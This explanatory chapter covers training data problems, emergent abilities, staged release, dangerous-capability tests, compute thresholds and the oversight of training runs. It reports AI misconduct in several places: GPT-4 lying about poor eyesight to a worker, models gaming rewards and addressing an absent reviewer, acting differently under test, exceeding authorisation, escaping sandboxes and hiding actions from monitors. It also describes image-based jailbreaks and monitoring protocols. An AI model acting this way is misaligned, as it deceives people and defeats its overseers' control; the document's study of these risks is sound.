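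The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the corrupted documents' share of the training data was less than a twentieth as large. They still had their effect. This weakens the argument that a large enough dataset makes up for its noise, at least for documents that an attacker has designed to be consistent with each other. It also means a filter that catches a fixed percentage of bad documents may become less adequate as a dataset grows. The planted fault was harmless, and the experiment did not establish whether more complex faults would behave the same way or survive the rest of a commercial model's training.

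Datasets made of links have another weakness, because whoever controls a web address can replace the picture after the dataset's creators have checked it. LAION computed hashes of its images in 2023 so that users can compare each download with its hash and reject any picture that has changed. The same hashes later helped LAION find the abuse images.

### Personal data

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Rachel Hong, Jevan Hutson and colleagues examined about 0.1% of the pool published by the DataComp team, which had taken more care over privacy than most dataset creators. They found thousands of images of credit cards and identity documents, such as passports and driver's licenses, and more than 800 job applications that they could link to real people. Some of the applications revealed disabilities or the results of background checks. The researchers also estimated that automatic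 face blurring had missed about 102 million faces in the whole pool.

Models that the *DataComp* team trained on images with blurred faces could still classify people's race and gender well above chance. Removing private images is also difficult. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private details about children, and LAION removed every match, but other people had already copied the dataset. A network can also memorize pictures, and deleting a photograph from a website does not remove it from a network that has memorized it. Networks are more likely to memorize pictures that occur many times in their training data, and Birhane and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en consists of duplicates.

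The LAION datasets remain the most common open choice for training networks like CLIP, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. LAION now asks people for their contact details before they download the cleaned English data, which gives it some record of who has the dataset. However, the people in the pictures still have no practical way to learn that they are in it. Hong and colleagues argue that privacy law should stop treating everything on a public web page as free to collect, because someone who posted a résumé in 2015 could not have expected it to become training data.

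## Abilities found after training and the decision to release

A developer can filter the training data and forecast a larger model's loss before paying for the training run, but neither step shows what the finished model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that predictable loss makes ever larger models a fairly safe investment, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen when people use the models. The paper came from Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 to build and study large language models.

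### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter model was right 80% of the time. DeepMind's Gopher did little better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions at every size below 6 billion parameters, but scored 60% at 280 billion. The share of working programs written by a Google model hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

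These jumps are compatible with the scaling laws because loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to an addition problem, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 nats to nearly zero. The average loss then falls by only about 0.00003 nats. Ganguli and colleagues compare the averages to seasons and the individual abilities to daily weather, which is much harder to forecast.

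Developers may also overlook an ability because nobody has thought to ask for it. To show this, the researchers had language models predict whether people arrested in Florida would offend again, a task for which US courts use a program called COMPAS. They chose this task because they think language models should never do it. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted a new offence 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS made more such errors in both groups. The experiment shows that a model can be put to a questionable use that its developers never intended or tested, but it is weak evidence of a dangerous skill because neither program is reliable.

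Ganguli and colleagues expected companies to release such models anyway, for money, scientific interest and prestige. About a year after GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States began announcing models of similar size.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the sudden jumps a name and a definition. An ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a chart, performance stays close to random guessing up to some size and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

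| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving math word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

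GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the task in the last example, and its developers suspected that the network's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of broadly the same design, later succeeded at it.

Wei and colleagues thought that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. Chinchilla did well on MMLU although it was smaller than Gopher, and better data can lower the threshold further. They had no convincing explanation for the jumps in ability, and warned that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved with size even among small models whose accuracy was still close to chance.

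### Whether the jumps come from the metric

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that warning into a general explanation. Write p for the probability that a model gets one token of an answer right, and L for the number of tokens. If errors are independent of one another, then

probability that the whole answer is correct = p^L

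average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures give very different impressions of the same progress:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Wrong tokens, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.11 to 0.60, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily down the table. Small tests exaggerate the jump further. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so a test of 100 questions has a 91% chance of recording no correct answers.

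Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens, the sudden improvement became gradual, and with enough extra test questions even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported. One gives credit only if the output matches the expected text exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The researchers also made small image networks that improved smoothly seem to gain an ability suddenly, by counting only the pictures that the networks reproduced to within a fixed error.

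The formula is an approximation because it treats errors as independent. Schaeffer and his co-authors concede that they are not, since a model that forgets to carry a digit may get several digits wrong. They also wrote that they were not claiming large language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones appear to be artifacts. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, quotes Schaeffer making the stronger claim that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergent abilities.

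For safety, the strict metric is often the right one. A program that breaks into a server has to work from start to finish, so a model is of little use to an attacker until it gets nearly all the steps right. The sudden rise in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew slowly. But if the skill did grow slowly, a developer who counts wrong steps can predict the rise, which corrects Wei and colleagues' claim that nobody could. Counting wrong steps requires a test for the ability, however, so it would not have revealed the ability to predict reoffending that Ganguli and colleagues found.

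### Later evidence on sudden abilities

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the team also measured the probability of the right option, which can rise gradually, and found the same threshold. Another continuous measure began to improve earlier, but the team doubted that this reflected better answers. Models of different sizes with equal loss did about equally well, so a small model trained for longer could also cross the threshold.

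Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which Schaeffer and other researchers published in 2024. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but gets it wrong if one of them has 0.5. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the model will divide its probability among the wrong answers.

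Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small networks to add long numbers. The copies differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some copies succeeding on numbers longer than those in training and others failing almost completely. As the networks grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they would have seen a sudden jump when a model fell in the successful cluster. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss.

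They found a similar split in a language model with 500 million parameters after randomly resetting its last layer and retraining it 80 times. These networks are all small by present standards, and nobody can afford to train the largest models hundreds of times. If the finding carries over, a developer who finds no dangerous ability in one small model cannot be sure that another model of the same size would also lack it.

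Irregular results are also common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed another team's experiments on 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, it got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Results on one set of common-sense questions followed a smooth trend in one laboratory's experiments and an irregular one in another's, where details such as the number of answer choices differed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later review, concludes that careful metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity. Models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities if they learned from the same data, even when nobody can predict those abilities.

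### GPT-2 and staged release

If a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, the decision to release the model is the developer's last chance to prevent some of the harm. In 2018 most machine-learning researchers routinely published their results, code and models. That February, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) questioned this practice. Its 26 authors, from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere, expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, from automated hacking to personalized propaganda. They urged researchers to think about misuse before publishing and to learn from computer security, where people who find a flaw often withhold the details until it is fixed.

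A year later OpenAI put the idea into practice. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, introduced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. Citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", the company withheld the full model and published only a much smaller version. It released the rest in stages:

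| Date in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.56 billion |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recounts that OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models. Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of abuse and gave outside researchers access. When it released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it warned that the researchers' findings, or misuse of that model, could still change its plans for the largest one.

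Critics objected that withholding a model prevents others from checking claims about it, that talk of danger was good publicity, and that determined groups could train their own copy. The day after the announcement, the teaching and research group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which set out a case for release because that side had received little careful attention. Its author did not claim to know the right answer, and thought that judging the risk of misuse required experts from several fields. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University confirmed the point about copying when they released a model the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

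The evidence that OpenAI and its partners gathered was mixed. In one survey by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of readers found news articles written by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Another group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of text from the largest version, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November, however, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model. The lack of such evidence could mean that the threat was exaggerated or that the delay helped.

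Emergent abilities weaken the case for staged release, because experience with a small model may reveal little about a larger one. Ganguli and colleagues made the same point about studying harms in small models. Staged release also leaves the developer in control of the evidence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, since auditors chosen by the developer might fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

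### Restricted and open image generators

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator, but kept the model on its own servers and admitted only a small group of users. At first it did not let them share realistic pictures of faces. It invited a million people from its waiting list in July and opened the service to everyone in September. Because every request passed through its servers, OpenAI could refuse requests, close accounts and change its filters as it learned how people misused the system.

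Stability AI also planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the parameters. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the parameters 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Stability AI officially released the model in August. The software included a filter for sexual images, but anyone who ran it on their own computer could remove the filter or train the model further on photographs of a particular person.

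Open release let outside researchers examine Stable Diffusion and trace its faults to LAION's data, which they could not do with DALL-E 2. It also let artists and programmers adapt the model without asking permission. But Stability AI could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, whereas a company that runs a hosted service can quickly tighten its rules.

### Tests of image and voice models

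A system card is a developer's report on the risks it tested for in a system, the results, and the precautions it took. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that could accept images, but kept that feature from most users until September, when it published a system card for GPT-4V, the version with vision.

One of the main concerns was that GPT-4V might be able to name a stranger from a snapshot. CLIP had already identified celebrities without being trained to do so. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, and it refused more than 98% of them in tests on photographs of celebrities, politicians and OpenAI employees. The company also trained it to decline questions with no basis in the picture, such as whether a person looks trustworthy. Testers could sometimes get around safeguards by putting a harmful request into the image as writing or a diagram.

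OpenAI had tested the model with Be My Eyes, an app that describes surroundings to blind people, and some of its users wanted to know about the faces of the people they met, as sighted people do. A rule against answering such questions protects strangers from surveillance, but it also keeps blind users from getting this information.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, could listen and speak. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined it before OpenAI completed its system card in August. In rare cases, the model suddenly began speaking in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI restricted it to a few approved voices and added a program that stops the conversation if the voice changes. OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by voice, which raised correct refusals from 83% to 98%. Spoken conversations with the model shifted people's opinions on political questions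 65% as much as conversations with humans did.

Emotional reliance was harder to test, and OpenAI could learn its extent only after release. A test lasting a few weeks cannot show what happens after a year of daily conversation. OpenAI had noticed testers using the language of attachment, such as telling the model that this was their last day together. It wrote in the system card that these remarks seemed harmless but that their effects over longer periods needed study. Millions of people had already been using GPT-4o for text since May. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users excessively. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI restored access for paying customers. In October it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people,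 showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone cause severe harm or cause it on its own. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, check whether the model could obtain money and computers and copy itself. The testers found early versions ineffective at this. During the trial, however, GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight and persuaded a freelance worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

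Companies soon made such tests part of a fixed procedure. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the following May. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised to define risks they would consider intolerable and to assess their models against them. The details differ, but the usual procedure is as follows:

1. The developer chooses a kind of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describes the level of ability at which new precautions become necessary.
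2. Testers build tasks that approximate that ability and give the model tools, several attempts and good instructions. Some also remove its training to refuse.
3. They compare the results with the described level, often with a safety margin.
4. If the model has reached the level, or if they cannot rule this out, the developer adds safeguards, limits access or withholds the model.

Testers measure each new model directly, so this procedure doesn't depend on predicting emergent abilities. But when an attack fails in testing, someone with better tools might still get the model to succeed. Some models also recognize that they are being tested, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, and may behave differently as a result. The developer usually sets the level, runs most of the tests and decides what to do about the results.

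On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in its framework, for cybersecurity. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities, and the version OpenAI released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model's successor. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

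Limiting access makes sense for Astra, where the main worry is who uses the model. It would help less with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm even when its user is trustworthy. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 in 2019 because of harm it could only imagine, but by 2026 it had test results to go by.

### Sexualized images and the EU ban

Some of the most widespread harm from image models came from abilities that were already known. "Nudification" programs alter a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear naked. People had been making fake pornography of real women with neural networks since 2017, and OpenAI had removed sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data partly because it expected such use. People have downloaded apps for making pornographic fakes hundreds of millions of times, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

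Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group had not seen the users' requests, so it could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people who had not consented. Entrevue reports that Grok contributed to millions of non-consensual explicit images, which goes further than the group's estimate. After an international outcry, Grok's developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, announced in January 2026 that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

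xAI could have guessed most of what a capability test before release would have shown. It controlled the servers, and other companies' image services already refused such requests, so the failure was in its choice of safeguards. Many smaller nudification apps pose a different problem, because their makers can build on openly available image models and publish no safety policies. Tests designed for a few companies' most capable models do not cover these apps.

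Governments responded by regulating nudification tools. In December 2025 the UK government announced plans to outlaw making and supplying them, adding to an existing offence of creating nudified images (Geo News, *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*). In the European Union, a ban under the AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and sound that show identifiable people naked or in sexual acts without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material.

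Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, says that providers may not offer systems in the EU that can produce this material unless they include adequate technical safeguards. The ban also applies to anyone who uses a system to produce it. A general image generator therefore remains legal if its maker takes sufficient precautions. This gives companies such as xAI a legal duty to take precautions, as OpenAI did voluntarily with DALL-E 2.

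Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Pressure on app stores and search engines may work better than pursuing each app's maker, since people find most of these apps through a few large companies.

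Philipp Hacker, a professor of digital law, told Entrevue that the ban would make such images harder to create and force large companies to think more about protection. It will be hardest to enforce against services based outside the EU and people who run a downloaded model at home. Its effect also depends heavily on what counts as an adequate safeguard. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

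## Overseeing the training run itself

Capability tests, staged release and the EU's nudification ban all apply to models that already exist. They work best if a model can do little harm before people outside the company use it. But OpenAI was only testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they included an unreleased model.

Tests of nearly finished models had also missed serious faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored some of it after adding new tests and monitoring. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during badly configured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us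 that misalignment of this severity was present".

Some oversight has therefore moved to the training run. Governments use the size of a run to decide which developers have extra duties. Companies have promised to test models during training and to stop if their safeguards fall short, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their training.

### Why governments count training compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal or voluntary duties apply. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, comparable to the agency that inspects nuclear sites, to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute. Projects below that level would not need licenses or audits.

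Compute appeals to regulators for four reasons:

1. People can measure it.
2. A developer knows roughly how much a run will use before the run starts.
3. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous.
4. Few organizations have enough compute for the largest runs.

If all this is true, a government can pick out the few models that need close examination before anyone builds them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that compute is excludable, meaning governments can keep some users from getting it. Compute depends on physical chips, which come from a few suppliers.

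Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released openly in 2024, is easy to measure. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ that American rules have used. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the model would not cross either threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of this size.

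Many companies don't publish how much compute they use for training, and it is not always clear what to count. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Training the small model may take little compute, but its abilities depend on the compute used to train the larger one. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) treat distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways for developers to stay below a legal threshold.

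A developer chooses the model size and the amount of data in advance, so it can forecast compute before there is a model to test. But people can also add compute after the main run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning (training a finished model further for some purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. For Llama 3.1 that would be under 3.8 × 10²³ operations, too little to move it across either threshold.

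Users can also spend more compute each time they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or choose among many answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this might make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. Counting this compute toward the threshold would not solve the problem, because the same model could fall on either side depending on how someone used it. The extra power has limits, though, since a model at the level of GPT-4 given 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to use most of it well.

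The link between compute and capability is the most disputed part of the argument. Scaling laws support it, but OpenAI made GPT-5 more capable than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halved it every year, for example, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

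Small specialized models are another problem, since a model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen but need far less training compute than a chatbot. The US executive order of 2023 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but such a rule helps only in fields its drafters thought of.

Very large runs are still difficult to carry out and to hide. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. But a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable,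 but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider compute an imperfect measure but still the best tool available for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny, provided that regulators then use other tools too. They see promise in effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, and in combining compute with capability tests or the number of users.

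Hooker and these two authors disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a first filter works if it rarely misses dangerous models, even if it also flags harmless ones. Flagging a harmless model creates some unnecessary work for its developer, but if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the filter gives nobody a reason to examine it. Such misses are probably still rare among the most capable general models, since these have come from companies that train on a very large scale. Hooker's objection is hard to answer for specialized and distilled models.

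### Laws that use compute thresholds

The following rules all rely on training compute:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Tell the government about training plans and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
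| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework (large companies only), report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU uses its threshold much as Heim and Koessler recommend. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for serious harm on a large scale. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly closes the gap left by a threshold that covers only pretraining.

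None of these laws requires permission to start a training run. They mostly require developers to publish documents, test models and report incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the California and EU rules, covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might evade its overseers. TensorFeed describes this framework as the legally enforceable subset of OpenAI's safety practices, while the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework goes further.

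### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies themselves have set the strictest rules about training. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set precautions for each. Anthropic pledged to pause training if a model's abilities called for precautions the company did not yet have in place.

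Anthropic also promised to test models during training each time effective compute quadrupled. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests at least every time it doubled, according to a summary in the online discussion *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. As compute grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, it doubles 3.3 times and quadruples 1.7 times, so OpenAI's rule requires at least three tests and Anthropic's requires one or two. More frequent tests give a company a better chance of noticing an ability that appears suddenly. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* approves of such rules in general but considers OpenAI's danger levels too high.

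In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its Preparedness Framework to two main levels, "High" and "Critical". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with High capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is Critical. OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026, when it slowed development of its unreleased model Astra because it thought the model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

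Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that governments would then turn them into law. According to gu-log's critical blog post *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), OpenAI and Google published similar frameworks, but no other company promised to stop training, and the US government did not legislate. The new version replaced fixed conditions for stopping with a published list of safety goals, which Anthropic does not treat as commitments.

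The blog overstates how alone Anthropic was, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three early company policies it compared set conditions for halting development. But Anthropic's problem was real, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Critics can answer that a pledge to pause matters only when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage, and that Anthropic gave up its pledge because keeping it might have done so. A company that sets its own goals can also change them when they become inconvenient.

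### Training pauses in 2026

Within a few months of Anthropic's change, both companies had paused some training anyway:

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its environments for reinforcement learning | About a month, from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
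| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer, longer for some |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | The start of its next pretraining run | From November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, during training in February, its model Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved three days earlier, changed the tasks and resumed training. It had to redo little training because staff noticed the behavior during the run.

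By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thoughts. During the April freeze, it rebuilt its system for managing training environments and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could exploit. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed warnings that turned out to be correct.

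Anthropic then tested the effect of such faults by training a model on 80 of its environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, the closed system meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, did nothing as severe. This is good evidence that faults in a run can produce a dangerous model. But all 80 environments were flawed, so the experiment does not show how much harm results when only a small share are, as is usual.

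OpenAI's summer pause followed the Hugging Face attack. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all the training runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
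2. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise they should stop the activity.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products.

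Anthropic at first told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Twelve days later it disclosed that it had paused some of its own reinforcement learning. It told Axios that it had needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

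OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence behind the company's confidence in Astra. OpenAI had simulated the test from which the July attack began, with tempting opportunities to break into other systems. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed these tests itself, and a model trained after a well-known failure may do well on tests of that failure without being safer elsewhere.

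In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, citing an OpenAI blog post. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have begun around 20 September. Either the 2 September date is wrong or OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing.

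OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training now takes place without internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, and claimed to have found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

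In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told both organizations it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

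### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is acceptably safe. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments to justify putting a system into service in a particular setting (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI and included development, by which it meant designing and training a system as well as adding safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

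An engineer who argues that a finished machine is safe can inspect the machine, but a training run keeps changing the system that the argument is about. The developer has to show that the run will stay safe even if the model becomes more capable or acquires a bad goal along the way. A simple case might combine four claims, and events in 2026 raised doubts about each:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Reason for doubt |
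|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach outside systems | Agents have tried to escape and failed | OpenAI's test agents reached the live internet |
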